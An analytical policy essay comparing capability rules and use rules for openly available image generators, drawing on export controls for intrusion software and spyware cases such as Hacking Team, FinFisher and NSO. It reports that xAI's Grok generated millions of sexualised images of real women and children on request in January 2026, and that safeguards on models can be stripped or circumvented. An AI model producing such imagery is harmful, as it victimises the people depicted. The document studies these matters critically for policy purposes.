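# Regulating capabilities versus uses for openly available image generators: lessons from controls on intrusion software

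## Where the law can act on software that anyone can copy

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or alters an existing picture as the user asks. Most people use these programs for illustration, design or amusement, but some use them to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII is sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM is sexual images of children, including generated ones where the law covers them. Governments can try to prevent these uses with two broad kinds of rule. A capability rule restricts a tool because of what it can do, whoever holds it. A use rule forbids or punishes harmful acts done with a tool, without restricting the tool itself.

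Governments already faced this choice in 2013, when a group of exporting states agreed to control the trade in tools for intrusion software, which is built to get into a device undetected or past its defences and to take data from it or control it. Spies and criminals use it, and so do engineers whom companies pay to find holes in their networks by attacking them. Like an image generator that anyone can download, it can be copied for free, and hobbyists, researchers and criminals all build on code that others have published. Both are dual-use, meaning that they have legitimate as well as harmful uses. Breaking into a network is a crime unless the owner asked for it, and whether a nude picture of an adult is legitimate likewise depends on the agreement of the person in it. Nobody can tell from the code whether that agreement was given. The comparison is weaker for CSAM, since no one's permission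 makes it lawful.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

To build an image generator, a developer adds random noise to a very large set of captioned pictures and trains a network to predict that noise. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until the predictions are good. The finished parameters are called the model's weights. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, with the user's words guiding each step. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the whole generator, and doesn't need the training pictures or the data centre used for training.

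Some developers publish their models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt, as opposed to models they can only access remotely on someone else's server. To run an open-weight image generator at home, a user needs the weights file (typically several gigabytes), free software to load it, and a computer with a gaming graphics card. After the download, the user needs no account or internet connection. Gomes describes the same development for language models, with compressed versions running on consumer hardware without the monitoring that comes with a cloud service.

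Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples to change what it produces. It takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. Plain fine-tuning rewrites all the weights and produces a new file as large as the old one. An adapter, often called a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), stores only the change. For a table of weights *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapter holds two smaller tables, *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns, and the program uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The adapter therefore has *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers, while the original table has *mn*. If *m* and *n* are 1,000 and *r* is 8, the adapter has 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

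A rule that forbids certain models is awkward to draft when the harm comes only from combining a model with an adapter. The adapter produces nothing on its own, and the model it modifies may be one that millions of people use for ordinary purposes.

Developers can try to prevent abuse by leaving sexual images out of the training set, training the model to avoid them, or adding a filter that checks each picture. But people who run the model on their own computers control all the software and can undo these safeguards. Gomes reports that this takes little effort, though the evidence is mostly about language models. Gomes adds that customers can also weaken the safeguards on a closed model if the company sells them fine-tuning.

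People have good reasons to run an image generator on their own computers. An illustrator can train an adapter on her drawings without handing them to a company, and nobody can withdraw the tool halfway through a book. A design studio can work with pictures of an unreleased product that it could never upload. Artists who draw nudes or battlefields can avoid hosted filters that refuse lawful work. Researchers need the weights themselves to look for bias inside a model, repeat a colleague's experiment exactly, or produce sample fakes for training detectors. Gomes extends the privacy argument to governments. Those without large data centres often have to choose between running limited models on their own servers and sending their data abroad, and open weights improve the first option. He also concedes that the benefits and dangers come from the same property and are inseparable.

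### Grok in January 2026

The operator of a hosted generator can filter, log and change it because it runs on the operator's servers, whereas a generator run on a user's own computer is outside its maker's control. Events on the social network X in January 2026 showed the value and limits of an operator's control. X belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok has a public account there. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly.

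Many users asked Grok to undress women and children. For the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised. Its definition was broader because it included men and children as well as women, and swimwear was enough for an image to count.

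The Center's most often repeated figure, more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 found in its sample, about one in every two hundred images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the 23,000 as a minimum count of CSAM, but it is an estimate, and some images that fit the Center's definition may not meet the legal one. Even after a large reduction, the figure would still be thousands of images in eleven days.

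X changed the service twice within a week. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On 14 January it stopped all users from having the Grok account edit real people into revealing clothing, and it blocked the generation of such images on X in countries where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Users had nothing to install, and they could not keep the old version. Governments could also block Grok outright, as Indonesia and Malaysia had done the weekend before the second change.

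The fix was only partial. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the nonprofit AI Forensics had found ways around the new limits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June still found explicit generated material on the platform. The effectiveness of an operator's control therefore depends on the operator's willingness to use it. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok.

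If xAI had published the same image editor as open weights, it could still have released a safer version on 8 January, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept using it. A website hosting the weights can delete its own copy, but neither it nor the developer can delete copies that people have already downloaded. Blocking a web address would not stop those copies from working, because they can run offline.

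### How much abuse there is

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, regularly publishes counts of AI-generated CSAM. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 criminal images and videos for 2025, and a little over 15,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, and the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

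These numbers show a change of format more than a surge in volume. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the rise in the total at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Without videos, the 2025 total is roughly 4,600 stills, a fall of about a third. IWF analysts also had the impression that people who used to make stills had moved to video. The number of stills has since risen again. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025 (slightly below the estimate of 4,600).

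These figures are counts of what analysts found, and the IWF cautions that they depend on where its staff look and what the public reports. Generated videos were still only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. But 65% of them fell into Category A, the most serious of the three British categories, compared with 43% of other videos.

Open weights probably account for some of the growth. Developers released several open video models in 2025, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately, though the charity says only that this "may also have contributed". According to the IWF, the most realistic material comes from people with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master, which suggests locally run generators. But its analysts also found hosted companion chatbot sites, advertised on mainstream social media,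 that would generate criminal images on request. The totals are broken down by format and severity, so they don't show how much material came from locally run generators and how much from hosted services.

Children are reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service where under-18s can ask for intimate images of themselves to be taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images will have been made with ordinary photo editing.

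Figures for adults are rougher. Batista Cabanas's *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* puts worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps above 705 million but gives no source, and downloads don't measure how many images were made. Conger and colleagues offer a firmer comparison, citing academic research on one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 43,000 items within days, though they were pictures rather than videos and mostly milder.

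### From training to sharing

Several separate acts, often by different people, take place between a developer's data centre and a victim's discovery of a picture, and a law can apply to any of them. Besides regulating capabilities and uses, legislators can impose a safeguard duty, which requires a developer or operator to build in protections and test them, and create a supply offence, which makes it a crime to make, adapt or provide a tool for a harmful purpose.

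| Link in the chain | Who acts | Rules that fit there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer with a large computing budget | Safeguard duty |
| Release | The same developer, who keeps the model on its servers or publishes the weights | Capability rule, safeguard duty |
| Adaptation | Anyone with a suitable computer | Supply offence |
| Hosting | Websites (hosts) that store and offer models uploaded by others | Supply offence, capability rule |
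| Possession | Everyone who has a copy | Capability rule |
| Creating an image | The user | Use rule |
| Sharing it | The user, and the platform that carries the image | Use rule, safeguard duty |

Few organisations can carry out the activities in the top row, so a regulator could quickly contact them all. But restricting those activities also affects illustrators, studios and researchers. Rules on the activities near the bottom affect almost nobody except wrongdoers, who are numerous and act in private, often abroad.

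Many people in the middle of the chain adapt models and share them. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models of all kinds on Hugging Face in 2025, and notes that users increasingly upload their own adapters and fine-tuned versions. Offenders also adapt ordinary models to produce CSAM and sell the results, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The IWF found one web page with links to models adapted to the likenesses of 128 named victims. The images were already illegal in Britain, but the adapted models were not until the Act made it an offence to supply them.

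One company can control much of the process behind a hosted generator. xAI trained Grok, ran it, created the pictures on request and owned the network that published them. But the British regulator could act on only part of this. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with one another on a service like X, so the regulator had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Three days later, a use rule came into force in Britain that made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one. Ofcom's case against X was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to the duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation in January and had not reached a decision by early December, when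 an EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

With open weights, each link in the chain may belong to a different person in a different country. Governments chose export control to regulate intrusion software by capability. It applies at only one point in the chain, when a supplier needs a government licence to send a listed item abroad.

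## What the export control on intrusion software covers

The states that agreed on this control belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in Vienna where governments coordinate their export rules for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996, according to the *General Debate Statement* that Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, gave to an arms-trade conference. It replaced a Cold War committee of seventeen states that tried to keep weapons technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Members of that committee could veto one another's exports, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019). Wassenaar has no declared target and no veto. Its 42 members include most large industrial economies, as well as Russia and Ukraine, but not China or Israel.

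Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items. A group of technical experts discusses changes, and a yearly meeting adopts them by consensus, so a single government can block an amendment. Members usually judge items by their military value. In one revision, according to a statement by the Arrangement, they dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights because they no longer considered them militarily significant.

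A change to the list has no legal force until a government writes it into national law. The EU does this through a regulation that binds every member state directly, most recently with the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025). That edition also includes some emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed on, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as a first. The United States adopted the 2013 entry on intrusion software only in 2021, after security companies and researchers objected to its first proposal in 2015. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) counts at least 22 non-member states that follow the lists voluntarily, including Israel, though Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than Wassenaar's.

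The Arrangement covers only transfers between countries, as Korzak (2025) emphasises in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*. A company can write spyware, store it and sell it to the police of its own country without an export licence. Export law also does not govern how the police then use it, even if that use is unlawful.

### The wording of the 2013 entry

After the Arab Spring, journalists and campaigners revealed that Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, had supplied surveillance tools to governments that abused them. Wassenaar members responded by adding two entries to the dual-use list. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole country. It applies only to products that analyse the content of traffic on a national backbone network, extract and index that content, search it by personal identifiers such as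 names or email addresses, and map people's relationships. Korzak reports that this entry caused little dispute.

The other addition, on intrusion software, had a large effect. The current list dates from December 2025, and the core phrases Bromley and Brockmann quote from it also appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Software must meet two conditions to fit the list's definition of intrusion software.

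One condition is that the software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for running code safely. The list gives three examples of these countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored where only data belongs. Address space layout randomisation shuffles where a program keeps its parts in memory, so that an attacker can't predict their locations. Sandboxing confines a program so that a fault in it can't spread.

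To meet the other condition, the software must extract data from the device, change data on it, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

Ruohonen and Kimppa argue that this second condition covers much of the security industry, since a firewall extracts data from a network and an antivirus program extracts data from a computer. But an ordinary firewall doesn't evade detection or defeat protections, so it fails the condition on stealth or force. Their complaint that the definition is also too narrow seems stronger, because many attacks exploit logic errors and need no outside instructions. For example, if a website shows a customer's records to anyone who changes a number in the address, a thief can take the data without evading antivirus software or breaking out of a sandbox. A tool that automated this theft would probably not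 count as intrusion software.

The drafters also explicitly excluded debuggers and other tools for studying how programs work, software that enforces copyright restrictions, and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment. Some of these might otherwise meet both conditions. For example, a program that reports the location of a stolen laptop has to hide from the thief and send data out, much as spyware does.

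Members defined intrusion software but did not put it on the control list. Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 instead cover equipment and software specially built or adapted for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. Entry 4.E.1.c covers "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means the specific information a developer needs. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that they wanted to curb trade in systems like FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police. They did not want to control the exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) and rootkits (tools that conceal an intruder) that researchers often use. Listing intrusion software itself would also have meant that anyone who took an infected laptop abroad was exporting a controlled item.

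### An exploit, a testing product and a spyware server

An exploit that gets round address randomisation and makes a phone run an attacker's instructions meets both conditions for intrusion software, but that alone does not bring it under 4.D.4. However, spyware companies use exploits to put their product on a target's phone, and an exploit built for that job looks a lot like software for delivering intrusion software. Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments apply the entries to exploits, and one official told them that the exception is when somebody passes on a flaw so that it can be fixed. A company that sells exploits for use in spyware also read the entries as covering exploits. The negotiators told Just Security nearly the opposite. Each state interprets the list for itself, so the same file could need a licence in one member state and not in another. Instructions for writing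 the exploit fall under 4.E.1.c, unless they are part of "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", two exceptions that members added in 2017.

Commercial penetration-testing products, which hired engineers use on a client's network, typically contain a collection of exploits, produce disguised programs that evade antivirus software, and provide a console for controlling compromised machines. Because they generate, deliver and command intrusion software, their functions put them squarely within the entry. The US proposal of 2015 explicitly mentioned such products.

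A spyware control server is the computer from which a police force or intelligence agency sends commands to infected phones and collects the messages and recordings that come back. Its whole purpose is command and control, so entry 4.A.5 covers the machine and 4.D.4 covers the software on it. Access Now, a digital rights group, reads the control as also covering the systems that infect the target's device. The control doesn't cover intrusion software itself, so the program on the victim's phone is not on the list. This probably matters little, because a customer can't do much with the program without the server.

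The engineer's console and the police server both send instructions to a machine whose defences have failed, and both bring data back. Only the owner's consent separates them, and the code doesn't record it. A related problem, raised in Just Security, is whether an auditor's rootkit really differs from the tool that installs it. If the installer is part of the rootkit, Wassenaar members controlled software they meant to leave uncontrolled.

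Members made permission part of the test in one place. Software that sends updates to other people's devices also changes programs remotely, but a note to 4.D.4 exempts it if, among other things, it "operates only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator" of the receiving system. A manufacturer can build that check into an updater, but the maker of a testing product can't, because the product is meant to show what an attacker without authorisation could do.

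The entry on internet traffic avoids this problem because few legitimate products index a nation's email by name. But an individual engineer uses much the same intrusion functions as an intelligence service.

### A licence decision

A company in Germany that wants to sell a phone-monitoring system to the interior ministry of a country outside the EU first has to check the system against the list. The control software falls under 4.D.4 and the server under 4.A.5. Manuals and training may fall under 4.E.1.a, which covers the know-how for using listed items. If the system uses strong encryption, a separate entry may also apply. Classification can be hard for officials too, and one told Bromley and Brockmann that the national authority was trying to recruit a technical expert.

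Whether the company needs a licence also depends on where the system is going. The EU rules apply to exports from the Union, so the company would normally need a licence to sell to a ministry outside the EU but not to a French one. The rules are less clear if the company keeps the server in Germany and lets a ministry outside the EU log in. Bromley and Brockmann found that states disagree about who the exporter is in such a case, which part of the deal requires a licence, and whether using software without downloading it involves an export. If the company did the hacking itself and sent the ministry only the results, it might not be transferring a listed item that needs a licence. The same would largely be true of a hosted image generator, because its foreign users receive pictures while the model stays where it is.

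The application must name both the buyer and the end user, because they may differ. It also describes the product and its quantity, value and intended use. Officials can ask for the contract and details of any built-in safeguards. They usually consult other ministries, and some told researchers that intelligence agencies and the embassy in the buyer's country are especially helpful.

EU governments then have to judge what the interior ministry will do with the system. They must assess the country's human rights record and take special care if the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe has established serious violations there. They must refuse the licence if they see a "clear risk" that the buyer could use the item for internal repression or to "facilitate" it. The word "facilitate" matters because spyware doesn't injure anyone directly, but police can use it to identify people to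 arrest. However, EU law requires these human rights checks only for sales to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so a sale to a private company that does surveillance for the ministry might escape them.

Governments outside the EU have more freedom. Wassenaar recommends that members consider human rights before exporting weapons, but it has no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items, even though members adopted the intrusion software entry because of human rights abuses. Some states have adopted their own rules. Switzerland refuses licences for internet and mobile surveillance goods if it has reason to believe the final recipient will use them for repression, and since 2020 the US Commerce Department has been able to weigh human rights when it reviews a licence application for any item.

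Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on resale or limits on who may use the system and where. They can also refuse a licence, and in many countries the company can then challenge the refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the risk was real. Swiss judges ruled on two such refusals in 2018, one over software for Turkey and the other over telecommunications equipment for China.

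A list-based control therefore combines a capability rule with something closer to a use rule. Officials review a sale because of the product's functions, then allow or refuse it based on how the customer is likely to behave. This review partly makes up for a crude definition, because an official can approve a testing product for a bank and refuse it to a secret police force. It also depends on a seller who knows the customer and can wait for a decision.

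### Controls on unlisted items

Governments can also require a licence for products that are not on any list if they are worried about the expected use or user. These requirements, which officials call catch-all controls, are a kind of use rule within export law, since the same product may need a licence for one customer but not another.

| Control | What it covers | What makes a licence necessary |
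|---|---|---|
| List entry 4.D.4 | Software with the listed functions | Any export, whoever the customer is |
| US weapons catch-all | Any US-origin goods, software or technology, and some foreign-made items | The exporter knows that the item will help a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme |
| EU catch-all for surveillance (Article 5) | Unlisted items specially designed for covertly watching people | The item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war |
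| UK military end-use control, as amended in 2022 | Unlisted items | The item may be intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, or for their suppliers |

Unlike an ordinary criminal law against misuse, a catch-all puts the burden on the supplier, and does so before anyone has come to harm. Much therefore depends on what the supplier has to know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the American rules an exporter counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. Exporters must also resolve warning signs before they ship. If officials know something that the exporter doesn't, they can impose a licence requirement by notifying the company.

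The EU's Article 5 seems the most relevant to spyware, yet Bromley and Brockmann knew of no member state that had applied it and no company that had notified a government that it might be needed. They suggest that the wording may be the reason, because it requires both that the product meet the definition of a surveillance item and that there be a link to repression or serious violations. In October 2024 the EU issued guidance on when exporters should alert the authorities, which SIPRI (the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) has analysed. A British official said that Britain's version had been applied to exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. It may be easier to apply because it mostly depends on who the customer is, which officials can establish more readily than what the customer intends.

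None of these catch-alls covers a person who makes NCII. The American control in the table covers weapons, the British one covers state forces in embargoed countries, and an image generator does not carry out covert surveillance. A government could draft a similar rule for image generators, but a developer who publishes weights usually does not know who will download them or why.

### Software in the public domain

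The dual-use list has a General Software Note that exempts several kinds of software from all the entries. One exemption is for software "in the public domain", which the list defines as software or technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not affect this exemption, so an open-source program qualifies even if its author keeps the copyright, provided that anyone may pass it on. The note separately exempts software that shops or websites sell to the general public without restriction and that buyers can install without much help.

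The retail exemption does not extend to the part of the list on information security. Ruohonen and Kimppa see this as a loophole that could still let governments control almost any security tool. But that part is mainly about encryption, and the entries on intrusion software are in the part on computers. Published tools are also exempt from both parts under the public-domain exemption.

Two penetration-testing products with identical functions can therefore have different legal positions. The one that a company sells only to selected clients may need a licence, while the one that volunteers post online for anyone to copy does not. An exploit's legal position can also change when it is published. If a researcher emails unpublished code to a buyer abroad, she has transferred software that was not yet in the public domain, even if she posts it for everyone a few days later.

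No Wassenaar entry covers image generators as such, so the control on intrusion software does not apply to them, whether or not their weights are public. If members added an entry for them, weights that anyone may download and pass on would still be exempt once the developer published them, as would published adapters. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, explains that an AI model may count as software or as technology under the existing lists, and that public-domain material is generally exempt in both cases. The new entry would therefore affect only developers who keep their weights private, and they are the ones who can still supervise their models.

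Some releases would be harder to classify. Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids abusive uses. That term limits how people may use the weights but not whether they may share them, so the weights would probably still be in the public domain. A developer who gives weights only to approved researchers, and makes them promise not to share them, has restricted dissemination and could not rely on the exemption.

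Members could write an entry that overrides the exemption, as they already do with the retail exemption for encryption. But publishing on a website reaches nearly every country at once, so a licensing officer would have no specific destination, end user or stated purpose to assess. The officer could only permit or forbid publication to the whole world, which would make the rule a restriction on publishing, even though it was part of export law. Brockmann also warns that controls can't cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

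Rules about conduct avoid this problem. US law forbids American citizens and companies from supporting the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, and CSET points out that the ban applies even if all the software involved is open source. CSET adds that the ban doesn't raise the free-speech objection that requiring a licence to publish would, because it regulates what people do and not what they release. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Commerce Department to extend such rules to Americans who support foreign military, security or intelligence services.

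## What export licensing did to the trade in spyware

The control on intrusion software became binding across the EU on the last day of 2014, about a year after Wassenaar members agreed on it. The United States did not follow until 2021, and Korzak concludes that this gap limited or delayed the control's effect for several years. Most of the evidence on how licensing worked therefore comes from Europe.

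The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), the main changes for surveillance technology were the catch-all for unlisted items, an explicit instruction to consider the human rights record of the buyer's country, and a requirement that the European Commission publish yearly figures on licence applications and decisions. In 2018 a member of the European Parliament had complained that hardly anyone knew which exports governments approved, except through leaks and parliamentary questions.

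### Licences granted and refused

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover 2024. Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 4%. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, or about 6%. Refusals are rarer for other dual-use goods, with 487 in 2024 against 18,549 individual licences, a rate of at most 2.6%. Officials seem to be somewhat stricter about surveillance exports, but they approve nearly all of them.

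Only 18 of the 320 applications were for intrusion software. Another 233 were for systems that intercept phone traffic, and 46 were for software that helps police analyse intercepted messages. The small number for intrusion software could mean that few European companies sell it, that they sell it from somewhere else, or that they don't apply for licences. A low count is therefore weak evidence that little is being exported. For example, the German government told parliament in 2019 that it had issued no licences for such software since January 2015, yet a German company's spyware had turned up in Turkey in 2017.

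The refusal rate is also a poor measure of deterrence, because it leaves out companies that expected a refusal and never applied. To judge whether officials approve the wrong sales, an outsider would need to know which technology went to which country. The Commission publishes the types of technology and the destinations in separate tables, and it gives approvals only as a total for the whole EU. It told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that fuller figures might identify them. Human Rights Watch objects that the 2021 regulation never asked for company names and calls for figures by item, exporting state and destination together.

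Human Rights Watch asked the licensing authorities of all 27 EU member states for the data on these exports that they had sent to the European Commission. Seven supplied it, and eight replied that they had reported no such exports. The other 12 refused or, in one case, did not reply. These included France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are some of the largest exporters. Two governments asked the Commission how to answer, then sent refusals copied almost word for word from its reply.

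Sweden's figures have a different gap, since they may omit tools that extract data from phones. The Swedish company MSAB sells equipment that bypasses a phone's passcode and copies its contents, usually with physical access to the phone. The Swedish authority said such tools may fall outside the EU's definition of cyber-surveillance because they are not specially designed for covert use. According to trade data, MSAB has exported to India every year since 2023, though Human Rights Watch found no evidence that anyone there had used its products against dissidents.

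### Hacking Team, FinFisher and NSO Group

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold a system that gave police and intelligence agencies live access to computers and phones. In 2014 Human Rights Watch documented the Ethiopian government's use of it against journalists and opposition members abroad. That autumn Italy's economics ministry froze the company's exports on human rights grounds, but relented after the company protested. In 2015, with the new entry in force, the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, a type that covers many sales at once, often to several countries.

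In July 2015 an anonymous intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, which named security agencies in Egypt, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia among its customers. The following spring the Italian ministry withdrew the company's global licence, so it had to apply for each sale outside the EU. Italian officials must have known of the danger, since they had raised it themselves in 2014, but they gave up their power to stop the sales until the leak embarrassed them. In 2019 a new owner took over the company and renamed it Memento Labs.

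FinFisher, a group of companies based in Munich, made the spyware FinSpy, which can locate a phone, record its calls and copy everything stored on it. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy appeared in Turkey on a fake version of an opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for demonstrators. Munich prosecutors opened an investigation in 2019 and searched offices in Germany and Romania in 2020, according to ECCHR, a human rights law organisation in Berlin. The prosecutors also seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher had to stop trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022.

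In May 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers over a 2015 contract worth more than €5 million, as DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reported. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade publication, the managers allegedly hid the sale by naming a Bulgarian company as the seller and a customs directorate in Ankara as the buyer. The prosecutors say that the directorate did not exist, that the real customer was Turkey's intelligence service, and that FinFisher had no licence even from Bulgaria. There appears to be no public report of a trial or verdict since.

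The managers charged in Munich may yet be acquitted, but their company did not survive the investigation. The case was also simpler to bring than one based on what Turkish agents did with the software, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendants knowingly exported a listed item without a licence, and can do so without identifying a victim. By contrast, French judges are pursuing four executives of Amesys, now called Nexa Technologies, for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt, a case that began with sales made more than fifteen years ago. The executives deny the charges.

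NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its defence ministry licenses spyware exports under Israeli law. In July 2021 an international group of journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus against dozens of journalists, human rights defenders and others. NSO had sold Pegasus with official approval, so charges of unlicensed export, like those in Germany, were not an obvious remedy.

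In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli company NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supplying spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists. American suppliers then needed a licence to send NSO goods or software, which the department would refuse by default. Later that month the Israeli press reported that Israel's defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. If the reports are right, the American blacklisting tightened Israeli licensing more than the Wassenaar entry had in eight years.

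The department blacklisted NSO for what its customers had done, and the blacklisting restricted what NSO could buy. Because this was not a control on intrusion software, the department needed neither a technical definition of spyware nor Israel's consent. American penetration testers could ignore the blacklisting unless they did business with NSO. But its effect depended on NSO's need for American products, and a government can use this kind of pressure only against a company it has identified.

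Korzak lists other American measures that also target people and companies. The Treasury has sanctioned spyware companies, and the State Department has restricted visas for people involved in the trade. WhatsApp sued NSO, whose customers had attacked WhatsApp users.

### Ways round the control

A spyware vendor can avoid one country's export licensing by opening an office in another. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) calls this "jurisdiction hopping" and gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors did this systematically. The project's first dataset, from 2024, covered 435 companies, investors and individuals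 in 42 countries, including 49 spyware vendors. Vendors often had subsidiaries, partners and holding companies in other countries, so a licensing officer reviewing one application may see only a small part of a business.

A company can relocate without leaving the EU. Circles, an affiliate of NSO, exports from Bulgaria. Its product reportedly exploits weaknesses in the international phone network to locate phones and intercept calls. Human Rights Watch obtained Bulgarian data showing exports of intrusion software, interception systems and other surveillance technology to Azerbaijan and twenty other countries between 2020 and 2023, but the data don't include the exporters' names. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported, based on licensing records from 2018 to 2023, that Bulgaria's interdepartmental commission had licensed Circles' technology for export to Azerbaijan and Bahrain, among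 other countries.

Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani government's surveillance of journalists and activists. Bulgaria's foreign ministry responded that Circles' documents described uses such as fighting crime and terrorism and finding missing people, according to The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression*. This is a weak defence, because a secret police force can describe its targets as criminals or terrorists, and a licensing officer's task is to ask whether the description is credible. But the records do not show what Azerbaijan did with the equipment, and the best evidence of abuse there concerns Pegasus, not Circles' products.

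Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Its economics ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the risk to human rights and found none, although Rwanda's authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Polish officials already had the power to refuse the licence and a legal duty to consider human rights, so a better definition of intrusion software would have made no difference to the decision.

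Governments within the EU can also abuse spyware. Korzak notes that several member states reportedly used NSO's products without triggering export controls. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament concluded that some of these states had broken EU law.

Some companies don't apply for licences at all. SIPRI points out that software transfers are much less visible to officials than shipments of goods, so enforcement depends on special methods, such as audits that use digital forensics. In 2024 the EU's member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering controls on all dual-use goods, from machine tools to nuclear equipment. They carried out 1,353 compliance audits, recorded 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties. The European Commission doesn't say how many of these concerned surveillance.

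### What governments gained

Licensing did create records that would not otherwise exist. Human Rights Watch later used Bulgaria's files to connect Circles to particular buyers and to ask ministers to justify themselves. But the records' value has depended on leaks and persistent requests, because most governments that hold them refuse to publish them.

The control also gave officials leverage over companies that stayed within their reach. Italy could revoke Hacking Team's global licence because the company needed one. But licensing screened sales poorly. Officials refused few of them and approved several to governments with known records of abuse. The leak may have hurt Hacking Team's business more than the ministry's decision did.

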